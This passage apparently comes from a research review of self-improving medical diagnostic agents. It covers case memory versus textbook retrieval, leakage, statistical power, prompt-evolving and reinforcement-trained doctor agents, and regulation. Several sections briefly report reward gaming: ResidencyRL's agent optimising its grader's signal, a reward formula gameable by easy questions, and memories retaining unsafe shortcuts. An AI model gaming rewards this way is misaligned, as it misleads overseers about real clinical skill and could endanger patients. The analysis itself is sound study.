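Seven of the eight arms use the same frozen model, with the same instructions, patients and list of possible diagnoses. The eighth uses no language model.

| Arm | What the program retrieves for each patient |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Mismatched notes | Lessons from practice that fit other patients |
| Textbook passages | Passages from a general medical textbook |
| Encyclopedia entries | The entries from which the simulator made its patients |
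| Published cases | Reports on real patients, with their diagnoses |
| Raw simulated cases | Records of simulated patients, with their diagnoses |
| Distilled lessons | Rules the agent wrote after mistakes with simulated patients |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | The closest simulated cases, whose most common diagnosis is the answer |

Every arm that puts text in the prompt should get the same number of tokens, perhaps 1,000. Giving each arm the same number of items would be unfair, because a textbook passage is usually much longer than a lesson. A second run with 8,000 tokens would be fairer to the textbook, whose passages take up more room. Any filter for irrelevant lessons should also apply to the textbook passages.

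Researchers should run at least one open-weight model on their own computers, so that nobody can update it during the experiment. The same model should invent the patients and write the lessons. If a stronger model did either job, some of its medical knowledge could enter the store and be mistaken for a benefit of practice.

The simulated arms also have to leave out book material. Li and colleagues stored this material alongside the patient cases and also describe using it to test new rules. The proposed experiment would test the rules on other simulated patients instead.

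The comparison should also control for formatting errors. In *MedEvoEval*, Qwen3.5 made at least one error in how it wrote its actions in 86% of visits. A program that repaired the format without adding any medical content raised its total score from 0.339 to 0.461, a far larger gain than memory produced for Qwen-Turbo on new cases. Notes that happened to show a model how to phrase a test request could have a similar effect, so every arm should use the repair program.

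### What each comparison would show

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Mismatched notes and no memory | The effect of a longer prompt and general advice |
| Distilled lessons and mismatched notes | The benefit of lessons that fit the patient |
| Textbook passages and no memory | The benefit of ordinary lookup |
| Encyclopedia entries and textbook passages | The advantage of having the simulator's own source |
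| Raw simulated cases and encyclopedia entries | Whether turning entries into patients adds anything |
| Published cases and raw simulated cases | What real patients add that invented ones lack |
| Distilled lessons and raw simulated cases | Whether reflection adds anything to storing cases |
| Raw simulated cases and the vote | What the language model adds to copying the neighbours |

The most important comparison is between raw simulated cases and encyclopedia entries. If the doctor agent does just as well with the entries, simulating patients is extra work with no benefit over using the encyclopedia directly.

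If cases work better than encyclopedia entries, the reason may be that the retriever finds the right disease more often among cases, since one patient's description usually resembles another's more than it resembles an entry. To rule this out, the program could retrieve cases as usual and then replace each one with the entry it came from, so that both versions point to the same diseases and differ only in their text. If the cases still worked better, rewriting the entries as questions and answers, without inventing any patients, would remove the difference in format.

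The simulator already has every patient's diagnosis, so it could fill a case base with raw cases without a doctor agent treating anybody. Only the lessons depend on the agent's own mistakes. If the raw cases work better than the entries, but adding the lessons to them doesn't improve the results, then simulation is useful but the agent's practice isn't.

### Three test sets

The easiest test uses new patients from the same simulator, and these patients favour the simulated cases and the encyclopedia entries about equally. Rheumatic heart disease would be a good disease to study, because Li and colleagues' cardiology agent diagnosed it correctly 9% of the time before practice and 82% afterwards. If one retrieved encyclopedia entry produced the same jump, the agent would not have needed the practice. Saving the store at several points during practice would also help, since accuracy in cardiology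 and nephrology rose fastest over the first 2,000 patients.

Exam questions would test whether the text helps with a different kind of task. The vote can't produce answers to such questions, so this part of the comparison would leave it out.

The hardest test would use real hospital records with diagnoses that no store contains. Before practice began, the researchers would set aside perhaps 40 of Agent Hospital's 339 diseases and remove them from every arm's material. Copying the diagnosis of a similar stored case would then always fail, as it would have for DxEvolve's two new diagnoses in Beijing. Removing the diseases is unfair to the textbook, which normally covers rare ones. A second run should restore the textbook's missing passages, since a hospital would be choosing between a complete textbook and an agent with limited experience.

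### Strong models and MAI-DxO

Agent Hospital's memory helped o1-preview far less than it helped GPT-3.5 on the exam, so a result from a weak model might not hold for the models that hospitals would use. The researchers should also run every arm on one of the strongest current models. If that model is available only through its provider, they should alternate between arms so that an unannounced update affects them all equally.

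Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows how accurate a system can be without learning from earlier patients. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. The researchers did not update the model's weights, and the system has no store of past cases.

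The newer results appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases from hospital records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%. Press accounts describe the same kind of panel and mention no accumulated case memory.

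Much of this accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with a short prompt, and that the panel added only about four points. With the panel, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

But newer models don't always benefit less. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5.5 went from 72% to almost 87% with the panel, and that it scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without it. These figures suggest that the benefit of stored cases could depend on the task as much as on the model's age, though they don't predict how much a strong model would gain, because a panel is not a case memory. Adding each of the proposed stores to MAI-DxO would be a demanding test, because the system already solves most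 of the cases without them.

### Screening for leakage

Leakage means that information about the test answers has reached the agent in a way that wouldn't happen with a new patient. The most obvious route is the store. A program should compare every test case with every stored item, looking for shared runs of words and high embedding similarity, and people should read the closest pairs. If they remove a case, they also have to remove any lesson the agent wrote from it, so each lesson needs a record of its source.

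Plotting accuracy against each simulated patient's similarity to the closest stored case would be more informative than using a single cutoff. Any cutoff would be arbitrary, since simulated patients all resemble their neighbours to some extent. If the benefit disappeared for patients with no close match, the agent would mostly have been matching new patients to stored cases.

A store of published cases may also contain the test cases, so it would have to exclude them and any other report on the same patients. Nori and colleagues didn't let the doctors in their 2025 study use search engines, partly because the journal's cases are online.

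The model may also have memorised test cases during training, and a retrieved note might prompt it to reproduce a memorised answer. Nori and colleagues held back their 56 newest cases until they had finished designing their system, MAI-DxO. Most of these cases were more recent than the models' training data, and MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 as on the older cases. The proposed experiment should likewise report results on recent cases separately, and its retrieval settings should be chosen using questions that don't count towards the result.

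A simulation can also give hints through missing information. In Nori and colleagues' early trials, the reply "Not Available" suggested to doctors and models that they were on the wrong track. An agent that practises on thousands of such cases could learn to use this hint. The researchers replaced the reply by having the program generate plausible results. Physicians who checked 508 replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

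Finally, the scoring shouldn't reward an agent for learning the simulator's vocabulary. Nori and colleagues' automatic judge accepted a differently worded answer if the patient's care would stay largely the same, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of physicians. The judge's input should not show which arm produced an answer.

### How many questions it would take

Each arm would answer the same questions, so the right analysis is a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong. If the arms are equally good, each should win about half of these questions. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

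Let ψ be the share of questions on which exactly one arm is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is about

n = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

If the arms disagree on 8% of questions and the true difference is one point, the comparison needs about 6,300 questions. The arms would disagree on around 500 of those, with the better arm right on roughly 283 and the other on roughly 220. MedQA's English test set has only 1,273 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 2.2 points. MIRAGE has 7,663, but those about research findings would need separate scores.

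The 8% disagreement rate is an assumption. Two arms that each answer 96% of questions correctly can't disagree on more than 8% of them, so strong models might disagree less on an exam. Open-ended diagnosis is noisier. The p-value for relevant versus mismatched cards in *MedEvoEval* implies that the two arms disagreed on 25 of the 100 cases, split 15 to 10. At that rate, detecting a one-point difference would take about 19,600 cases.

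Detecting a one-point difference is therefore unrealistic with real records, but detecting a five-point difference would take only about 780 patients. By the same calculation, a comparison using the 50 Beijing patients whose diagnoses were absent from DxEvolve's memory could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 19 points.

The researchers should name the comparison between simulated cases and encyclopedia entries as their main one before they start. If they treated all seven possible comparisons on an exam as equally important, the strictest step of Holm's correction would raise the number of questions needed from 6,300 to about 10,000. They should also decide in advance what counts as a tie. With 6,300 questions and 8% disagreement, the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points either way, so an observed difference near zero would rule out a benefit of a full point.

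More test questions can't correct for an unlucky set of practice patients. In *MedEvoEval*, Hui Zhang ran the same memory setting twice on the same 100 cases, rebuilding the memory each time. The agent diagnosed 13 cases correctly in one run and 12 in the other, but its average total score differed by 0.014. The proposed experiment should build its lessons from several separate groups of simulated patients. It should also run the no-memory arm twice, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

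The computing cost looks manageable. Zhang's comparison of relevant, mismatched and absent cards took 3,624 calls to language models for 300 visits, or about 12 per visit. At that rate, seven arms with 780 patients each would need about 66,000 calls, not counting repeats or a second model. Zhang's whole project used about 106,000 calls and had no external funding. Paying for the calls would probably be easier than finding 780 real patients whose diagnoses are missing from every store and whose records don't reveal the answer.

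## Doctor agents that change their prompts or weights

A doctor agent with a frozen model and fixed instructions can improve only through its case memory and how it searches that memory. Other agents also rewrite their own instructions, and some train the model's weights on simulated consultations. Changing the weights would answer Xu and colleagues' objection that notes in a prompt are only a memo. It wouldn't show that the agent had learned medicine, though, because training can also fit the weights to the quirks of a simulator or the preferences of a grader.

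The smallest step beyond adding notes is to learn which notes are worth retrieving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a score *Q* to each stored experience and update it after every task that used it:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old).

Here *r* is the reward for the task and α sets how far the score moves. If *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure and α is 0.2, a note with a score of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success and falls to 0.4 after a failure. For a new task, the program shortlists similar experiences and then ranks them by a combination of similarity and score. With the memory frozen, the agent's success rate on held-out tasks was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the best rival memory. The tasks included programming and household chores in a game, but no diagnoses.

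### EvoClinician's changing instructions

*EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent edit its own prompt. Its simulation uses 915 cases from reports in ten medical journals. The agent starts with a short summary of the case and can ask the patient questions, order tests or submit a diagnosis. A judge model scores the diagnosis from 0 to 100, and a fixed table assigns a cost to each question and test.

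After each case, a grader model reads the transcript, the score and the costs, and labels every action as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or a critical error. Another model, the Evolver, uses the labels to add, merge or delete short rules in the agent's prompt, and to store the most instructive actions in the case memory, each with its situation, result and label. Both models receive the score but not the correct diagnosis, so a lesson can't simply name the disease that the agent missed, as Agent Hospital's lessons can.

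Each case comes up only once, so every score comes from a case the agent hasn't practised on. The results with Gemini 3 Pro were:

| Agent | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no memory | 48.2 | 1,380 |
| Fixed prompt, retrieval from past transcripts | 50.7 | 1,490 |
| EvoClinician, only the memory changes | 55.3 | 1,390 |
| EvoClinician, only the prompt changes | 56.7 | 1,315 |
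| EvoClinician, both change | 59.8 | 1,275 |

Changing only the prompt raised the score by 8.5 points, and changing only the memory raised it by 7.1. Together these exceed the full gain of 11.6 points, so the benefits overlap. The prompt, a short list of rules that stays the same for every patient, helped slightly more than the memory, a growing store of cases. Much of what the agent could learn here was apparently general advice on how to work through a case.

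Labels on individual actions also helped. Without them, the Evolver had to work from the transcript as a whole, and the score fell to 54.6. When the grader ignored costs, the score stayed at 58.6 but the average cost rose to 1,510, presumably because the agent ordered more expensive tests.

The other three models gained 9.1 to 10.6 points. Yufei He and colleagues take the weaker models' smaller gains as a sign that an agent needs basic reasoning ability to improve itself. But all four models improved by 23% to 25% of their starting score, so the weaker ones benefited about as much in proportion.

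Some of the new rules only make sense inside the simulation. In one example, a 36-year-old woman has had dizziness and blurred vision for years, and the agent asks for a neurological examination. The simulator replies "not available", because the published report didn't include one. The grader labels the request inefficient, and the Evolver adds a rule that ends "do not request exam items that are not recorded". In a clinic, this examination would be one of the first things a doctor would do for this patient.

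The patient's answers can also reveal the diagnosis. If a report lacks a detail that the agent asks about, the patient model invents one consistent with the hidden diagnosis. In the same example, the agent later requests the levels of six named substances in the fluid from a brain cyst, and the report contains exactly those six. The agent's model may have read the report during training, or the transcript may have been edited. The cases come from real patients, but Yufei He and colleagues didn't test the agent outside the simulation, and they warn that its scores don't establish clinical safety.

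### SEA and the decision of what to remember

*Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (Li, Du and Guo, 2026) describes SEA, a diagnostic agent that changes its weights as well as its memory. Training by reinforcement learning changes the weights so that SEA is more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. Its memory has a small store of recent cases and a separate store of general rules. Besides giving a diagnosis, SEA can add a case, remove one, or summarise removed cases as rules.

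The reward for each patient is

r = ± 5 w_d − 3 w_m (n/K).

The first term is positive for a correct diagnosis and negative for a wrong one. In the second, *n* is the number of cases in the small store and *K* is its capacity, so a full store lowers the reward. Over a sequence of patients, the weight *w_d* rises from near zero while *w_m* falls towards zero. The agent therefore earns most of its reward for keeping the store small at first, and for correct diagnoses later.

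Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the store is 60% full. A correct diagnosis then earns 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 points and a wrong one earns −3.4. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same patient several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.35, so each correct attempt is 1.25 points above it and each wrong one is 3.75 below. Training then makes the outputs of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, with limits on how much the model can change.

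The formula rewards the agent for clearing out old cases, whether or not the rules it writes from them help with later patients.

Li, Du and Guo tested SEA on two collections. MedCaseReasoning consists of published case reports, and SEA trained on other reports from the same collection. ER-Reason contains emergency-room cases, which SEA met one after another with its weights frozen, learning the correct answer after each. In both, the model chose from 200 similar diagnoses. The scores for Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models they trained, were:

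| Version of the model | MedCaseReasoning | ER-Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.1% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked cases | 72.1% | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned, with memory added afterwards | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without memory | 77.3% | 59.1% |
| SEA | 92.5% | 72.1% |

SEA scores 15.2 points higher than the next-best version on the case reports. The paper's 19.6% figure is the same lead as a percentage of the next-best version's score.

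The obvious next test would be to switch off SEA's memory after training. If it still scored around 92%, the weights would hold most of what it had learned, but Tu's robotics experiment is a reason not to assume they do. The 77.3% in the table doesn't answer this, because it comes from a separate model that never had a memory.

The paper also comes close to comparing stored cases with fine-tuning on the same cases. The untrained model scored 42.5% with ten cases from the training set in its memory, while fine-tuning on the whole set gave 72.1%. Li, Du and Guo describe the ten cases as a sample and don't say that they resembled the patient, so the memory may have worked much like a mismatched one. That could explain why adding it to the fine-tuned model lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. A fairer test would store the whole training set and retrieve the ten closest cases.

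One ablation result is hard to take at face value. Without the penalty for a full store, the version with both kinds of memory scored 47%, while the full system scored 92%. A mild penalty is unlikely to account for a 45-point gap, particularly since the version with only the small store and no penalty scored 82%. Perhaps the training run behind the 47% went wrong, and repeating each run a few times would help show whether it did.

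The emergency cases are the better evidence of whether the gains carry over. Fine-tuning gained 27 points on the case reports but only 12 on the emergency cases, and reinforcement learning without memory gained 32 and 14.5 respectively. More than half of the gain from training the weights was therefore specific to the case reports, unless the emergency cases were harder to improve on.

An untrained model with the same memory did almost as well as SEA. GPT-5.2 scored 53.2% on the emergency cases without memory and 69.4% with it, 2.7 points behind SEA. Correct answers from earlier patients may have helped by showing which of the 200 diagnoses are common in an emergency room. DxEvolve's notes may have helped in the same way in Boston.

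Li, Du and Guo also report that SEA's accuracy over 100 patients was 35 percentage points higher than over its first ten. That baseline is imprecise, because accuracy over ten patients has a standard error of about 16 points. GPT-5.2 without memory improved by 13 points on the same measure, although it could not learn from one patient to the next.

### Training on simulated consultations

DoctorAgent-RL has no case memory, so whatever it learns goes into its weights. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen2.5-7B and about 8,000 training dialogues, drawn from real conversations between Chinese doctors and patients that a language model translated into English. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 of these dialogues, with added explanations of why the doctor asked each question.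 It then trained with GRPO on simulated patients built from the dialogues, with a random limit of two to ten turns per consultation.

The reward for a consultation is

R = 5 (F1_diagnosis + F1_advice) + a − 2b − penalties,

where *a* counts the questions that the simulated patient answered and *b* those it refused to answer. The penalties are two points for a badly formatted question and five for not reaching a diagnosis in time. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Yichun Feng and colleagues chose a fixed formula over a judge model so that the agent couldn't exploit the judge's weaknesses.

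The formula itself has two weaknesses. "Bacterial pneumonia" shares one of two words with "viral pneumonia", so its F1 is 0.5 and it earns 2.5 of the five points for diagnosis, although the treatments differ. Nine answered questions earn nine points, nearly as many as a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice, so an agent could score well by asking many easy questions.

This doesn't seem to have been the main effect of the training. The version that had only imitated dialogues asked even more questions, and its average score for diagnosis and advice was 6.5% lower. Skipping the imitation stage lowered the score by 5.5%. The full agent scored 53.9 out of 100 on the test dialogues, more than much larger models such as GPT-4o. But unlike the larger models, it had trained on dialogues from the same sources, so some of its lead may come from having learned how those sources phrase a diagnosis.

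Unlike the other agents in this section, DoctorAgent-RL was also tested with real patients. Twenty people consulted it online about their own health, and its diagnosis exactly matched the correct one for 14 of them (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%). The original Qwen model wasn't tested with these patients, so the result shows that the agent can hold a useful consultation but not how much the training helped. Yichun Feng and colleagues found little difference between diseases the agent had trained on and those it hadn't, but with only twenty patients, they could have detected only a very large difference.

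Yunghwei Lai, Weizhi Ma and Yang Liu, who helped create Agent Hospital, went on to help create Doctor-R1. Doctor-R1 trains a model's weights on consultations with simulated patients and also retrieves past consultations during training.

Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment of this kind. It trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated patients, covering 81 kinds of complaint. Some patients hide information or play down an emergency. Each consultation lasts up to 60 turns, and the agent also writes a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes.

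One of them is Wendi, a 33-year-old with swollen lips who takes "a blood pressure pill". The simulator reveals that the pill is lisinopril only if the agent asks for its name or type. The trained agent asks, and correctly diagnoses a reaction to the drug. A model probably already knows that ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril can cause swollen lips, so the practice teaches it to ask which drug the patient takes. That habit could help with many real patients, including those with diseases that the simulator doesn't cover.

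Gemini 3.1 Pro grades each consultation. The reward is

R = 3 (2D + 3M + C + N + H + S)/9 − P.

*D* rates the diagnosis and *M* the treatment plan, both from 0 to 1. The other four rate communication, notes, history-taking and conversational style. *P* is a penalty of up to three points for dangerous advice, invented facts and similar failures. The agent also loses points if a consultation goes beyond 30 turns, because without this rule it tended to ask about every possible symptom.

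On new patients from the same simulator, the average rating of the agent's treatment plans rose from 3.98 to 4.52 out of five. The share of consultations with a good list of possible diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. Among the difficult patients, the agent missed warning signs in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%. The same grading system had also supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues write that these results mainly show that the agent learned to optimise its training signal.

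They therefore rely on outside tests. On AMIE Mx, a set of 120 simulated patients who each return for two more visits, the management score rose from 80.1% to 88.4% and the communication score from 83.7% to 92.2%. The combined score for diagnosis and management hardly changed (90.4% and 90.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro graded both the training and this test, so the higher scores could partly reflect a style that this grader favors, as well as better medical skills.

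The doctors' preference is harder to explain that way. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 simulated cases, without knowing which agent was which. They favoured its information-gathering more often (90.7%) than its treatment plans (75.3%). The agent clearly learned to conduct a more thorough consultation, which human experts also value. The evidence that it makes better diagnoses is weaker, and Liévin and colleagues say the agent still needs testing with real patients.

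Liévin and colleagues also tried putting selected example consultations in the untrained model's prompt, and report that this didn't match the results of training. This is some evidence that weights can hold skills that a few examples can't convey. But a case memory can hold thousands of entries, and nobody seems to have trained one copy of a model on a set of simulated patients while another copy stored the same patients. The trained copy would make a useful ninth arm in the proposed experiment.

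Researchers should test the choice of reward separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) does this with much simpler simulators, for which researchers can calculate the best possible strategy. It can then compare how different rewards change what an agent asks, when it stops and what it does next. These simulators are less realistic, but they make it easier to tell a better strategy from one that only scores well with a judge.

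### Keeping old skills

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shengtao Zhang and colleagues give this and the cost of training as main reasons to keep the model frozen. But their experiments compare MemRL only with other methods that keep the model frozen, so they don't show how much forgetting fine-tuning would have caused.

Yichun Feng and colleagues checked DoctorAgent-RL for forgetting by having people chat with it about subjects outside medicine, such as travel plans. They concluded that it had fully kept its general abilities, while another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, gave rigid, template-like answers. The conversations were informal and unscored, so they could have missed a moderate loss. Running the original and trained models on the same general benchmarks would be a better check.

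A frozen model can't forget in this sense, but its memory can still make it perform worse, as happened when the fine-tuned model compared with SEA was given stored cases. Unlike forgetting, this decline ends as soon as the memory is emptied.

The memory itself can also forget. EvoClinician's has a size limit, and Yufei He and colleagues suggest deleting the entries with the lowest value of

α log(1 + times retrieved) − β × age.

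An entry about a rare disease may go unused for years. Its first term is then zero and its score falls steadily with age, so the program would delete it before a newer entry about a common cold. Yet the rare case is probably where the model would benefit most from a stored entry. In a medical memory, the score should also reflect how badly the model does without the entry.

### Copied errors and declining trustworthiness

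If an agent stores a wrong diagnosis as a correct one, it may retrieve that case for a similar patient, repeat the mistake and store it again. Simulators largely prevent this by supplying the official diagnosis, but a hospital may never find out that a diagnosis was wrong. The risk depends on how readily the model copies retrieved answers, which varied between models in tests by Yang, Guo and colleagues. The *StreamBench* results suggest that labelling stored answers as wrong may not be enough to prevent harm. No study seems to have planted a wrong case in a doctor agent's memory and counted how many later patients it affected, though this would be an easy experiment.

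A memory can do harm even when the feedback is accurate. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents build memories from harmless tasks in science, mathematics, programming and software tool use. The only feedback was whether each answer was right. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on safety, privacy, truthfulness, fairness and robustness, where these applied to the field.

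With the memory method ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2's trustworthiness score fell from 75.8% to 58.1% on tool use but stayed at about 85% on programming. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 46.2% to 39.5% on programming and barely changed on tool use. Some scores rose, including those for science with another memory method. The effect therefore depends on the model, the method and the field, and a doctor agent could become more or less trustworthy.

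Cheng and colleagues blame the rule for choosing which memories to keep. An agent that keeps whatever led to a right answer also keeps unsafe or unreliable shortcuts that happened to work. In medicine, an agent might learn to skip a question about suicidal thoughts because most of its practice patients didn't have any. This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't show that any bad answer came from a particular memory.

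Their remedy, TAME, adds a warning to each memory about the risks of reusing it. It also updates a usefulness score much like MemRL's, but changes the score more for memories that contributed more to the result. With TAME, GPT-5.2's trustworthiness on tool use fell only from 76.2% to 72.8%. In an ablation on science questions, removing the warnings lowered trustworthiness by at most 0.7 points, which suggests that they have little effect.

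Reinforcement learning could train the same kind of shortcut into a model's weights, where it would be harder to find. ResidencyRL penalizes dangerous advice to prevent this, but the penalties cover only the dangers its designers thought of.

### Removing a case and moving to a new model

A patient may ask a hospital to delete her record, or a doctor may discover that a stored diagnosis was wrong. Deleting the entry from a plain case base stops the agent from retrieving it. If a model was trained on the case, however, the case may have influenced billions of weights. The only sure way to remove that influence is to restore a version from before the training and retrain it without the case.

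Most of the agents that write lessons fall between these extremes. Each entry in EvoClinician's memory records which case and turn it came from, so a program could find and delete it. But the rules in its prompt are plain text, and the Evolver may have merged several of them. SEA's rules are also plain sentences with no record of their source, and the agent discards the original cases when it writes them. Deleting a patient's record could leave behind a rule that still contains a detail about her or repeats the mistake. DxEvolve avoids part of this problem by linking every note to its patient.

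Readable rules also make an agent easier to inspect, as DxEvolve's developers argue. Zhu and colleagues write that a real clinical environment requires every action to be auditable. A single medical resident rated SEA's rules and reasoning 3.9 out of five for correctness and 4.2 for overall trust, but only 2.6 for relevance to the case. Li, Du and Guo attribute the low relevance to writing general rules. A trained agent like DoctorAgent-RL can also write out its reasoning, but there is no list of what changed during training.

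A text memory is easier to move to a newer model than changes to weights are. GPT-5.2 could use SEA's memory system without any training, and GPT-4 seems to have benefited from rules that GPT-3.5 wrote in Agent Hospital. Weight changes can't simply be transferred to a new model, so DoctorAgent-RL's training would have to start again with each new base model. The simulator and reward could be reused, so repeating the training would take less work than developing it. Notes may also need revision, since a reminder that helped an old model may only distract one that no longer makes the mistake.

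Training uses computation before the agent is deployed, while prompt updates and memory use it during each case. SEA's training took a modest 48 GPU-hours or so for a model with eight billion weights, while ResidencyRL's 57,000 long consultations each need a simulated patient and at least eight grading calls. EvoClinician needs no training run, but its updates added about six seconds to the eleven it spent on each case. An agent with a memory also has to search it and read extra text for every patient. Training could therefore use less computation overall for a hospital network with millions of consultations, while notes could use less for a small clinic or a protocol that changes every few months.

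Li, Du and Guo suggest combining training with memory. They argue that privacy, safety and practical limits often rule out retraining a model while a hospital is using it, so they train SEA beforehand, and it then learns only through its memory.

### Regulating a memory that keeps changing

A product may need new regulatory review even if its model is frozen. In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared through the common 510(k) route must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This test applies to the whole device, not just the model's weights, so a case memory that changes the agent's diagnoses could plausibly require a new application.

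US law also allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, as long as the provider defined the changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them. Neither provision specifically mentions stored cases. It is also hard to describe in advance what an agent will write after it makes a mistake.

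A manufacturer could avoid much of this uncertainty by releasing the memory in versions. The agent would collect new cases and lessons in a separate store, and doctors would use the existing memory until the new one had passed a fixed set of tests for accuracy and safety. Agent Hospital already saved and compared versions of its rules. But the agent would no longer improve after every patient, and a useful lesson might not reach doctors until the next release, months later.
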